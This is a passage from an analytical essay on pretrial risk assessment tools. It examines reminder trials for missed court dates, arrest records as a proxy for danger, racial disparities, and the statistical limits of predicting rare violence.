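Fishbane and colleagues first studied the summons form. The old form had the warning about an arrest warrant on the back, while the new one had it in bold on the front, with the date and time at the top. Missed court dates fell from 47 to 40.8 percent, a relative drop of 13 percent. The second study was a randomized trial of text messages among about 20,000 summons recipients, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court in New York City*. Missed dates fell from 37.9 to 29.9 percent, a relative drop of 21 percent. Fishbane and colleagues conclude that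 a meaningful share of people who miss court are "effectively unaware" of it rather than skipping it on purpose.

People who face prison may have different reasons for missing court than people summoned for minor offenses. Public defender clients are more like the people who appear at bail hearings. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 of these clients in Santa Clara County, California, to receive automated text reminders or not. Judges issued warrants for missed dates to 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of clients with them, a reduction of about 20 percent. Reminders also lowered the share of clients jailed over a missed date from 6.2 to 4.8 percent. At these rates, reminders prevented one warrant for about every 42 clients who received them and kept one person out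 of jail for about every 71.

Larger effects than these deserve some suspicion. Law360's *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates* reports cuts of up to 40 percent, while Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Comparisons can also mislead, as in a study Gouldin reports from Coconino County, Arizona. There, 25 percent of people who got no reminder missed court, compared with 21 percent of those who got a message on an answering service and 6 percent of those who spoke to the caller directly. People who pick up the phone probably differ from people who don't, so some of that gap would exist without any call.

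In both randomized trials, about four-fifths of missed court dates remained after the reminders, which suggests that at least a fifth or so of missed dates in these groups were easy to prevent. The trials don't explain the rest, and treating them as flight would be a mistake, since a text message doesn't help a defendant who has no car or can't get a day off work.

### Zombie predictions

The trials support Koepke and Robinson's warning in *Danger Ahead* that tools built on older records may overstate today's risk. The paper calls such forecasts "zombie predictions" because the scores still reflect how the courts worked before a reform.

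The invented court released 1,000 people and scored them from 1 to 6. Suppose its county requires weekly check-ins for anyone with at least a 20 percent risk of missing a date. The court then starts sending reminders, and missed dates fall by a fifth at every score.

| Score | People released | Risk according to the tool | Actual risk with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 250 | 10% | 8% |
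| 3 | 200 | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 150 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 100 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 50 | 40% | 32% |

The tool still puts 300 people at a risk of 20 percent or more, but only 150 of them are now at that level. The other 150, who score 4, have to report every week even though their risk has fallen below the county's threshold. Each check-in is another appointment they could miss, and a violation can send them back to jail.

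The usual test of a tool, its AUC, would not reveal this error, because the reminders helped people equally at every score and so barely changed the ranking. The AUC falls only from 0.66 to 0.65. The county would notice the error only by comparing predicted with actual rates.

How much zombie predictions matter depends on how much a court has changed. Cutting missed court dates by a fifth would lower the rate for Kentucky's highest-risk group from 32 percent to about 26 percent. A tool still using the old rate would overstate the group's risk, but the group would not become low-risk. The error would be larger where a court has also reduced delays, offered rides or stopped requiring people to attend minor hearings. According to Law360, Kentucky's pretrial agency now enrolls everyone released before trial in court-date reminders, so the state's older rates may already be too high.

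### Do the replies work?

Defenders can say that courts have good reason to care about missed dates whatever the cause. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Strategies to Improve People's Appearance in Court* (2023) notes that missed hearings create extra work for staff and add to the backlog of cases. This seems right, and a court can send people text reminders without suspecting that they will flee.

But what a court can reasonably do to prevent a missed hearing also depends on how much harm it would cause. Gouldin cites an average cost of about $19,000 to detain one person before trial, which is a lot to pay to avoid rescheduling a hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Showing Up for Court* describes a study of ten years of Philadelphia data in which police, lawyers, victims and witnesses missed court more often (53 percent) than accused people did (19 percent), though the police are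 not scored for it. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2024), Gouldin questions whether courts should expect perfect attendance, especially when their own scheduling is inflexible.

A county can answer the charge of zombie predictions by refitting its tool to recent data. In the invented court, a year of new outcomes would be enough to correct the table, but the county would have to refit the tool whenever its practices changed. If people with high scores get the most help, they will miss fewer dates, and the refitted tool may rate them as low risk. The court might then withdraw the help that was getting them to court. To avoid this, the designers need to know what help each person received. Refitting also doesn't change people's records, so a hearing that someone missed before the court sent reminders still adds to their PSA score, even if a text would have prevented the absence.

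Defenders add that scores can direct reminders and transport to the people who need them. This argument is weak for reminders, which are cheap enough to send to everyone, as Kentucky does, but it is more plausible for scarcer help such as rides.

### Could courts record and predict willful flight?

Gouldin wants future tools to predict flight separately and thinks researchers could gather the data. For every missed date, a court would need to record whether the person knew about it, why they missed it, how long they stayed away and whether they left the area. It would also have to record how hard anyone looked for them, because a year's absence may mean only that the police gave other work priority.

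Courts already have occasions to ask why someone missed a court date. Forty-nine states treat missing court as a crime, according to *National Guide to Improving Court Appearance* (Fishbane and Wilk, 2023). The Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* finds that four states require no evidence of intent for this offense, but that over two-thirds of jurisdictions leave room, at least on paper, to consider why the person was absent. Clerks would have to record the answers in a form that a tool could use. Many answers would be unreliable, since few people will tell a judge that they were hiding.

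Researchers have studied flight directly on a small scale. Gouldin describes work on alleged sex offenders who had fled across state or other borders. Half had traveled more than 370 miles, and 65 percent were living with friends or family when captured. Researchers can collect such facts, but to predict who will flee, they would also need the same facts about people who stayed.

A tool for predicting flight would probably also need inputs that the PSA leaves out, such as the defendant's money, family ties and contacts abroad. Staff usually learn these things in an interview, which the PSA's designers dropped largely to save money. The 2017 California bill would also have kept some of this information, such as housing and employment, out of the tools.

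Flight is probably rare, which also makes it hard to predict. Suppose 3 of every 100 released people fled, and a tool flagged 10 of the 100, including 2 of those 3. Eight of the 10 flagged people would not have fled. Judges also tend to detain the people they think most likely to run, so the records would have the least data on the cases that matter most. A county that released 5,000 people a year would see only 150 flights at a rate of 3 percent, and the true rate is probably lower. A usable tool would therefore need many courts to record the same facts in the same way, and at present they don't even agree on when to log a missed date.

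## Do arrest records measure danger?

A judge may also restrict or jail someone for being dangerous. Pretrial tools measure neither danger nor flight directly. For danger, most estimate the chance that police will arrest the person again before the case ends. Critics say this substitute is too broad, because it includes arrests for minor offenses that put nobody at risk, and skewed, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person did.

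### Minor offenses in a measure of danger

The PSA's new-arrest scale counts any arrest, even one by citation, and Colorado's tool counts any new criminal filing, including those from traffic stops. According to *Technical Flaws*, some tools also include the minor offense of driving on a suspended license in their definition of danger. Robinson and Koepke report that only a minority of rearrests involve an allegation of violence.

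Suppose police rearrest 160 of the invented court's 1,000 released people: 60 for traffic and other petty offenses, 70 for theft or drugs, and 30 for violence. A judge who reads the 16 percent rearrest rate as the chance that someone will get hurt overestimates that chance more than fivefold.

A broad definition of danger has some merit, because burglary and drug dealing also do harm and a community may reasonably want judges to consider them. But this doesn't justify counting driving on a suspended license, and designers can leave such offenses out, as the PSA's violence flag does. Including them also worsens the skew in arrest records, because police have the most discretion over arrests for minor offenses.

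### Offenses without arrests, and arrests without offenses

Most crime does not lead to an arrest. Police cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 percent of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The share that led to an arrest is slightly lower, because police also clear some cases without one, for instance when the suspect has died.

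Many crimes also never reach the police. The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks a large sample of people about crimes they have suffered, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025) gives the share reported to the police. The table below shows those shares multiplied by the arrest rates in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), which are based on police records in 16 states.

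| Offense | Reported to police | Reported offenses that led to arrest | All offenses that led to arrest (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | 18% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 24% | 6% |

The last column is a rough guess, because the two sources cover different years and places and define rape differently. But if it is even roughly right, someone who commits a sexual assault while on release will usually appear in the data as a success.

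Errors in the other direction are harder to count. In *Buffin et al v. City and County of San Francisco et al* (2019), a federal court described a woman who lost her airport job because she spent about 46 hours in custody, although the district attorney's office never charged her. If she had been on release in another case, the PSA's definition would have counted this arrest as a failure, whether or not she had committed an offense.

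### Errors in the outcome and errors in the inputs

Designers of risk tools use arrest records as the outcome to predict, and courts enter them into the tools as facts about the person. An error in the records affects each use differently.

Suppose that 500 of the invented court's released people live in a heavily policed district and 500 in a lightly policed one, and that 60 people in each group commit an offense before trial. If police arrest 30 of the offenders in the heavily policed district and 15 in the other, the recorded rates of offending are 6 and 3 percent, though the true rate in both is 12 percent. If any of the tool's inputs differ between the districts, a tool that uses arrest as its outcome can estimate up to twice the risk for people in the heavily policed one. If none do, it estimates 4.5 percent for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

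Inputs to the score can be wrong because arrest records miss crimes that police don't detect. The 21-year-old shoplifting suspect's new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3 without his pending drug charge. An otherwise identical suspect who carried the same drugs, but whom police never searched, would score 3.

Errors in the inputs are easier to detect, provided the outcome is measured accurately. If pending drug charges were a poor predictor of later offending, a test against true offending would reveal it, and the designers could give those charges fewer points. But when the same police practices shape both the inputs and the outcome, the test does not reveal such errors. Past arrests in a heavily policed district predict future arrests there very well, which makes the tool look accurate.

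When arrests are an inaccurate measure of offending, a problem Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call "label bias", an extra input can improve the prediction of arrests and worsen the prediction of offending. They prove this mathematically in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. The result contradicts a common assumption among designers that more information can only improve a prediction.

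Suppose, for example, that Anna and Ben were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for one in two offenses where Anna lives and one in four where Ben lives, so she probably committed four offenses and he probably committed eight. If people tend to move halfway back toward an average of four offenses a year, Anna will commit four next year and Ben six, but Anna can expect 2 arrests and Ben only 1.5. A tool that includes neighborhood will rank Anna as riskier, which is right about arrests but wrong about offending. A tool without it will rank them equally, which is closer to the truth about offending.

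The general rule is to drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. If arrests differed from offending only at random, more information would help. Nobody can apply the rule from court data alone, because it requires knowing how the input relates to unrecorded offenses. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 felony arrests from one large county, they had to simulate the offending, and whether to include neighborhood depended on what they assumed about its effect. The PSA leaves neighborhood out, but a person's criminal record partly reflects where they live.

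The same difficulty affects any claim about accuracy. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied the Florida data on the commercial tool COMPAS and found that common statistical models widened the racial gap already present in the records. They argue that correcting for bias may appear to reduce accuracy only because researchers measure accuracy against rearrest. This is a fair point, but it shows only that a corrected tool might predict offending better, since there is no record of true offending to test it on.

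### Overbooking in San Francisco

The best evidence on errors in the inputs concerns the charge that police record at the jail, over which San Francisco officers have wide discretion. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) gives the example of a person caught with one illegal gun whom an officer books for three. Prosecutors should correct this, but they take about 48 hours to decide on charges, and staff run the PSA within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home quickly.

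Lum and colleagues matched 1,916 records from the city's 2016 and 2017 PSA pilot to court files and wrote code that reproduced the tool's recommendations. They ran the code twice for each finished case, once on the booking charges and once on only the charges that ended in conviction.

| Result | Using booking charges | Using conviction charges |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "release not recommended" because of the charge | 29.4% | 8.7% |
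| Recommendation raised one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4 percent of cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges did.

The PSA's six-point scores do not depend on the current charge. Unproven charges could affect the recommendation only through the violence flag and through San Francisco's own rules, which advised against release for a list of serious charges and raised the level for others. So the study is stronger evidence against the city's framework than against the formula. But the formula also contributed, since 10.9 percent of people received a violence flag that they would not have received based on the charges they were convicted of. For example, a 20-year-old with another case pending gets 4 points and a flag if the officer books him for a violent offense, but only 1 point if the officer books him for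 a nonviolent one.

The current version of the PSA no longer includes these charge rules as a formal step, though many counties add their own. San Francisco's framework still had them when Skog and Lacoe tested the tool there for *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* (2021).

Unproven charges triggered an automatic recommendation against release for 24.5 percent of Black defendants and 18.1 percent of others. Yet the final recommendation became stricter for almost the same share of each group (27.2 and 27.5 percent). Lum and colleagues explain that more Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level before anyone considered the charge, so their recommendations had less room to become stricter. The similar shares therefore don't show that the two groups were treated equally.

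Treating convictions as the truth can understate or overstate what people did. Some people who committed the offense are acquitted or plead guilty to something less. Others plead guilty to an inflated charge, perhaps because they are in jail, and their conviction makes the charge look justified. The data also cover only public defender clients in one city and do not show what judges did with the recommendations. Boudin, a public defender at the time of the study, had just been elected San Francisco's district attorney, according to HRDAG (2020), the research group where Lum and Price worked. His new office would review the kind of charges that the study criticizes.

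### Drug arrests and the racial gap in scores

Drug offenses are the clearest case of unequal arrest rates. *Technical Flaws* cites research in which Black and white people used marijuana at similar rates, but police were 83 percent more likely to arrest Black people than white people for it at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at age 27. At the age-27 ratio, if police arrested 2 of every 100 white users, they would arrest nearly 7 of every 100 Black users.

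Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much such differences change risk scores. They calculated scores for 10,000 people with criminal cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record had nearly equal scores. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, Black people scored about 0.06 of a point higher, or 1.1 percent of the scale's range.

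Zilka and colleagues then estimated the offenses that never led to an arrest. They took arrest rates for each offense and group from national surveys and divided the number of arrests by those rates to estimate total offenses. If police make an arrest for 2 percent of offenses, for instance, 10 arrests imply 500 offenses, 490 of them unrecorded. The researchers assigned the unrecorded offenses at random, weighted toward people with more arrests, and matched people again on this partly simulated history. The gap grew to 7.1 percent of the score range, meaning that Black people scored an average of 0.36 of a point higher than white people with matching histories. On Virginia's tool, the gap grew from 2.8 to 10.7 percent.

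These estimates come from a simulation that uses national survey rates, which may differ from the county's. The main results assume that people with an arrest record committed all the estimated offenses. When Zilka and colleagues estimated that share instead, the gap became slightly smaller. Nobody knows how unrecorded offenses are distributed among individuals. Still, the Black-white gap persisted under every assumption they tried, while the gap between Hispanic and white people did not reliably grow, perhaps because the survey data on Hispanic people are limited.

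The study also shows a weakness in a common defense of the tools. A validation that compares people with equal arrest records would have found almost no bias here, and could not have found more, because it assumes those records are accurate.

### Are arrests for violence a better measure?

Defenders reply that arrests for serious violence track offending much better than drug arrests do. Fogliato and colleagues set out the evidence for this view before testing it. Police have less discretion when someone has been hurt. The racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the attackers victims describe in surveys. Earlier studies also found that police were less likely to arrest Black suspects in violent crimes than white ones, so arrests for violence do not seem to exaggerate Black people's offending.

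Fogliato and colleagues then examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in the 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each of the two was either Black or white. The table shows how often each offense led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
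| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This supports part of the reply. The skew in drug arrests makes Black people look riskier than they are, but no similar skew appears here. If anything, Black people look less risky here than they are.

But much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, where 89 percent of simple-assault offenders were Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent of offenders were Black, 54 percent did. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less, but they cannot tell which from their data.

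Location matters as much as race for a risk tool. Of two people equally likely to commit an assault, one in Nashville would be about twice as likely to have a rearrest on file as one in Memphis, so a tool built on both cities' records would underestimate the risk in Memphis. Rape seldom leads to an arrest, so a tool would also underestimate the danger from people who commit it. Errors like these would lead a judge to release people who are more dangerous than they appear, whereas critics usually warn that arrest data make people look too dangerous.

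No simple correction would fix this. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. Their data cover only offenses that police knew about, and some departments may not have submitted incidents that led to no arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places. Violent arrests are a better measure than drug arrests, as the reply argues, but they are still far from neutral.

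### Charges, convictions and surveys

Designers could count only rearrests that lead to charges. This would remove cases like Buffin's, and the delay wouldn't matter, because designers collect outcomes long after the event. But charges depend on prosecutors' choices. *Technical Flaws* cites research finding that Black defendants in federal cases faced more severe charges than white defendants, after the researchers controlled for many other factors. Counting charges also wouldn't by itself narrow the outcome, as Colorado's tool shows.

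Convictions require more proof than arrests, and the PSA already uses past convictions as inputs. A conviction on the current charge comes too late to help with a bail decision. Past convictions are also distorted, because detention leads more people to plead guilty, as Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found. Suppose that two people with clean records face the same weak misdemeanor charge. One is released, fights the charge and wins, while the other is detained, pleads guilty and receives a short jail sentence. At their next arrests, the PSA would add 3 points to the second person's new-arrest total, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the sentence.

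Victim surveys do not rely on police records. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, estimate about 2.2 million violent crimes in 2025, excluding simple assault. The FBI counted about 1.1 million from police reports, although its figure includes murder, which a survey of victims cannot. Surveys also miss drug offenses, which usually have no victim to interview. Their main limitation is that they can show how much crime a group of people suffered, but not whether a particular released person committed any of it. Researchers can use them to check a tool, as Zilka and colleagues did, but not to measure each defendant's outcome.

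The remaining way to measure offending is to ask people what crimes they have committed. Fogliato and colleagues note that most self-report research follows young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. People awaiting trial would also have a reason not to admit to new crimes.

### Broad outcomes or narrow ones

A designer who wants to predict danger must work with records that police and courts create, and choose how much to include. In the invented court, 160 people have a new arrest of any kind, enough to compare people by age and record with some confidence. But counting every arrest also includes traffic and drug arrests, which are the least relevant to danger and depend most on policing.

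In an illustrative group of 1,000 people, counting only violent arrests excludes most arrests for minor offenses but leaves 30 cases. Counting only serious violence might leave five, which is too little data to build a tool on. Real rates also fall as the definition narrows. In Kentucky, 26.3 percent of the PSA's highest-risk group had a new arrest of some kind, while Robinson and Koepke put the chance of a violent arrest at about 8 percent even for the people at highest risk of one. Yet the rare events are the legally relevant ones, and a new arrest for driving on a suspended license is not evidence of the kind of specific threat that justified detention in *Salerno*.

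## How far can a tool predict violence when it is rare?

Violence by people awaiting trial is rare, and rare events are hard to predict even when courts record them well. *Technical Flaws* illustrates this with the data set behind the PSA. In that data, 92 percent of the people the tool flagged for violence had no arrest for a violent crime before trial, compared with 98 percent of the people it did not flag.

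Critics can point out that 92 of every 100 people flagged had no violent arrest, while defenders can answer that flagged people were four times as likely as the rest to have one, 8 percent against 2 percent. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) reports a similar rate from the tool's first six months in Kentucky, where police arrested 8.6 percent of flagged people on a violent charge within six months.

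*Technical Flaws* adds that a tool designed purely for accuracy would predict that nobody will commit a violent crime. This is a good objection if a flag means "this person will be violent", but not if it means only "this person belongs to a group with an 8 percent risk", since we should then expect 92 of every 100 flagged people not to be violent. But a judge who thinks a flagged person will probably be violent overestimates the risk at least sixfold.

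### Why most flags are wrong

A tool's **likelihood ratio** is how many times more often it flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not. (This differs from the fourfold gap above, which compares flagged people with unflagged ones.)

In the invented court, police arrest 30 of the 1,000 released people for violence, a base rate of 3 percent. Suppose a tool flags 40 percent of those 30 people and 10 percent of the other 970, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so only 11 percent of its flags are right. The tool is much better than chance, but most of its flags are wrong because people with no violent arrest outnumber the others by about 32 to 1.

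Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns this arithmetic into a general limit. Let p be the base rate, s the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and q the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + q × (1 − p))

Dividing the top and bottom by q leaves only the base rate and the likelihood ratio (LR), which is s ÷ q:

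PPV = (LR × p) ÷ (LR × p + 1 − p)

Turning this around shows how strong a tool must be to reach a given PPV:

LR ≥ (PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)

At a base rate of 3 percent, half of a tool's flags will be right only if it flags defendants who commit violence at about 32 times the rate it flags other defendants (97 ÷ 3). Pollanen's results for other cases are below.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% of flags to be right | For 50% | For 75% |
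|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

To reach a likelihood ratio of 32 while still catching 12 of the 30 people, the invented court's tool could wrongly flag only 12 of the other 970, instead of 97.

Rates of violent arrest before trial fall mostly in the lower rows of the table. Pollanen puts the usual rate at 2 to 5 percent. Mayson cites a study of 26,821 people released in New York City, which found a rate of 1.8 percent for violent felonies and 3 percent for all violent offenses.

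### How strong the existing tools are

Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios between about 2 and 6. The PSA's figures fit this range. If 3 percent of the people in its data set had a violent arrest, a rate of 8 percent among those flagged implies a ratio of about 2.8.

The paper's direct evidence comes from one public data set, ProPublica's COMPAS records for 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. The "high risk" label for violence was applied to 39.6 percent of people who were later arrested for it and 9.2 percent of those who were not, a ratio of 4.3. Of the people labeled high risk, 47 percent were later arrested for violence. The base rate was 17.3 percent because the outcome was broader than a violent felony arrest before trial. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, 12 percent of the people labeled high risk would be arrested for violence.

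The AUC does not reflect this drop, because it measures only ranking and stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer. Pollanen calculates that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70 percent of flags are right when half the group has the outcome, but only about 10 percent are right when 3 percent of the group has it. A judge therefore learns very little about what a violence flag means from a study that reports only the AUC.

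Recalibration cannot solve the problem either. Suppose a court finds that people it had rated at a 20 percent risk really have an 11 percent risk. It should correct the figure, but the same 109 people will be above the cut-off, and the same 12 of them will be arrested for a violent offense. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the ratio unchanged at every cut-off. To raise the ratio, designers would need a formula that ranks people differently, and probably new information. Pollanen doubts that criminal records, which researchers have studied for decades, can raise it enough.

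### The surveillance ceiling

Heavy policing can make the ratio worse for some groups, a result Pollanen calls the "surveillance ceiling". The proof covers a simplified tool that counts yes-or-no markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them. It assumes that two groups have the same rate of violence, and that people who will be violent have the same number of markers in both. It also assumes that markers are more common among everyone else in the heavily policed group. A larger share of nonviolent people in that group then crosses the cut-off, while the share of violent people who cross it stays the same, so the ratio must fall.

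In Pollanen's numerical example, a tool counts ten markers to flag people as violent. Each marker appears in 15 percent of peaceful people in a lightly policed group and 35 percent of those in a heavily policed one. The tool flags 62.4 percent of violent people in each group, but it also flags 1.1 percent of peaceful people in the first group and 14.8 percent in the second. If 3 percent of each group is violent, 64 percent of the people flagged in the lightly policed group are violent, compared with 11 percent in the heavily policed group.

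The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The tool in the example has a ratio of 57 for the lightly policed group, about ten times that of the best tool Pollanen finds in use. If violent people in the heavily policed group also have more markers, the sixfold difference in correct flags narrows to about fivefold, and it shrinks further if policing affects only some of the markers. The PSA's violence flag is partly protected in this way, since a pending drug charge and an old drug conviction can together supply only 2 of the 4 points it requires. An officer's decision to book someone for a violent offense affects the flag more than those drug records do.

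As a check, Pollanen compares racial groups in the Broward data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, and a false positive rate 2.9 times as high (14.2 percent against 4.9 percent). This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the theorem assumes that the groups have equal rates of violence, and differences in the recorded rates would also produce unequal false positive rates.

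### Testing the wall

The formula is beyond dispute, and epidemiologists have long used the same relationship to explain why screening for rare diseases produces so many false alarms. The claim that tools cannot exceed a ratio of about 6 is open to dispute. Much of the support for it comes from one county and one commercial tool, and Pollanen applies a ratio measured on a broad outcome to a narrower one without evidence that the ratio stays the same.

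The ratio also depends on the cut-off. One example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item test. Its developers used the records of 618 patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario and sorted the patients into nine categories. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (Hart, Michie and Cooke, 2007) reprints the results, from which readers can calculate how much the ratio changes with the cut-off.

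| People flagged | Share of reoffenders flagged | Share of others flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories 6 to 9 | 59% | 22% | 2.7 |
| Categories 7 to 9 | 38% | 9% | 4.0 |
| Categories 8 and 9 | 16% | 1.6% | 9.8 |

So a single tool can have a ratio of 3 or of 10, and 6 is not the maximum. But in the invented court, the strictest cut-off would flag about 21 people, of whom 5 would have a violent arrest, and miss the other 25 people who would. About 16 of the flags would still be wrong. The table probably also overstates the test's accuracy, because the developers chose its questions using these same patients and only 38 of them were in the top two categories. Pollanen concedes that an extreme cut-off could make more than half of the PSA's flags correct, but it would flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

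Another weak point is that the base rates describe only people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among everyone arrested is higher. Pollanen calls the estimate conservative for this reason, but it is the opposite, because a higher base rate lowers the required ratio. The paper's better answer is that doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent would still leave a required ratio of about 16.

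Pollanen also converts the results into a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court would have to jail to prevent one violent offense. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so a ratio of 4 gives about 9 people at a base rate of 3 percent and about 13 at 2 percent. The idea comes from medicine's "number needed to treat", which is between 3 and 100 for effective treatments. But even a patient who didn't need a pill took it hoping to benefit, whereas a court detains people to protect others.

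The number is based on the assumption that detention prevents the offense. If jail only postpones it, or if the person attacks someone inside, the true number is higher. Some studies that Mayson cites find that detention makes later crime more likely, which would raise the number further. Offenses that never lead to an arrest could lower it, because detention may prevent some of those too.

The limit applies to a judge's intuition too, as Pollanen acknowledges. At a 3 percent base rate, a judge who jails people for being dangerous also needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time. This is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently picks out the violent few, and to tell judges how often a flag is right. Pollanen would print that figure, about 1 time in 9 at current performance, on the report. Pollanen also would not let courts use a "high risk for violence" label to support a confident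 decision to detain when fewer than 20 percent of such labels are right. At the same base rate, that rule requires a ratio of about 8, which is above Pollanen's range of estimates.

### Can a tool tell two people apart?

*Technical Flaws* also claims that the tools cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. It argues that models can place a person only within a very wide range, such as 20 to 60 percent, so almost everyone's range overlaps with everyone else's. If that were true, even the difference between 8 and 2 percent would mean nothing for an individual defendant.

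The claim cites a 2013 paper by the psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke, who first made the argument in 2007 with Christine Michie. The three started from the usual 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of samples. In category 5 of the VRAG, 35 percent of 116 people reoffended, which gave an interval of 27 to 44 percent. To get an interval for one person, Hart, Michie and Cooke put a sample size of 1 into the same formula, and the range widened to 3 to 91 percent. These individual ranges overlapped across all nine categories, and they concluded that estimates for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

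They admitted that the method was improvised, and illustrated it with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond. The formula gives a range of 12 to 99 percent for the chance of winning a single deal. But anyone who knows what is in the deck can work out that the chance is exactly 75 percent, even though the result of the deal is uncertain.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reject the calculation altogether. One person either reoffends or does not, so a sample of one cannot have a reoffending rate of 0.35, and the formula is being applied to data that could not exist. Changing the sample size cannot make a formula for a group's rate apply to an individual. With only one outcome per person, no method can measure how much individual risks vary within the group.

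Imrey and Dawid use two populations to show that very different individual risks can produce the same data. In one, everyone has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that only one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. Only repeated observations of the same people would reveal which population they came from. Researchers can make such observations of migraines, but courts cannot reasonably release someone repeatedly to see how often they commit assault.

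The 2013 paper used a different method on 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had a new sexual offense investigation, charge or conviction. Imrey and Dawid show that its "individual" ranges were really ranges for groups of people with the same score. They were wide because the sample was small, and they narrow as the sample grows. The PSA's developers had several hundred thousand cases. If 10,000 flagged people had a violent arrest rate of 8 percent and 10,000 unflagged people had a rate of 2 percent, the ranges would be about 7.5 to 8.5 percent and 1.7 to 2.3 percent, which do not overlap. The statement in *Technical Flaws* that there is "no statistical remedy" is therefore wrong about group rates.

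A group rate can also be a sensible guide to one decision. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replaces the VRAG's nine categories with nine jars of pennies, each with a different share minted in Denver. Two sisters bet on single pennies with tickets that pay a dollar if the coin is from Denver. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, 19 of them Denver pennies, one sister thinks 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket on the next draw. She cannot know which penny will come out, but she would soon lose money to her sister if she treated the earlier draws as irrelevant.

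The second sister has heard that Denver pennies became rarer from year to year, so she values the same ticket at more than 17 cents. Two reasonable people with the same counts can therefore reach different probabilities because one of them knows something more. Likewise, a judge who has learned a relevant fact about the accused shouldn't treat the group rate as final.

Hart and his colleagues are still right that people with the same score may have very different risks. The PSA's flagged group might consist of 100 people who each have an 8 percent risk, or of 8 people certain to be violent and 92 who are harmless. Nobody can tell which from the court data. But a judge's impressions do not come with a measured range either, and Imrey and Dawid point out that requiring narrow ranges for individuals would rule out every kind of risk assessment. They take no position on whether courts should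 use the tools, and consider other objections more legitimate. For example, two tools may put the same person in different categories, with no objective reason to prefer either tool.

### What probability would justify detention?

A judge who accepts that a defendant has an 8 percent risk of arrest for a violent crime must still decide whether that is enough to justify jail. Statistics can't settle that question, and the law sets no threshold. Anthony Salerno argued that no probability is enough, and the Supreme Court rejected his argument.

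Pollanen uses "more likely than not" as a benchmark, by analogy with the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. The federal standard for dangerousness, clear and convincing evidence, is higher. Federal judges in a 1982 survey that Pollanen cites put it at about 75 percent on average. No flag from current tools comes close to meeting either standard.

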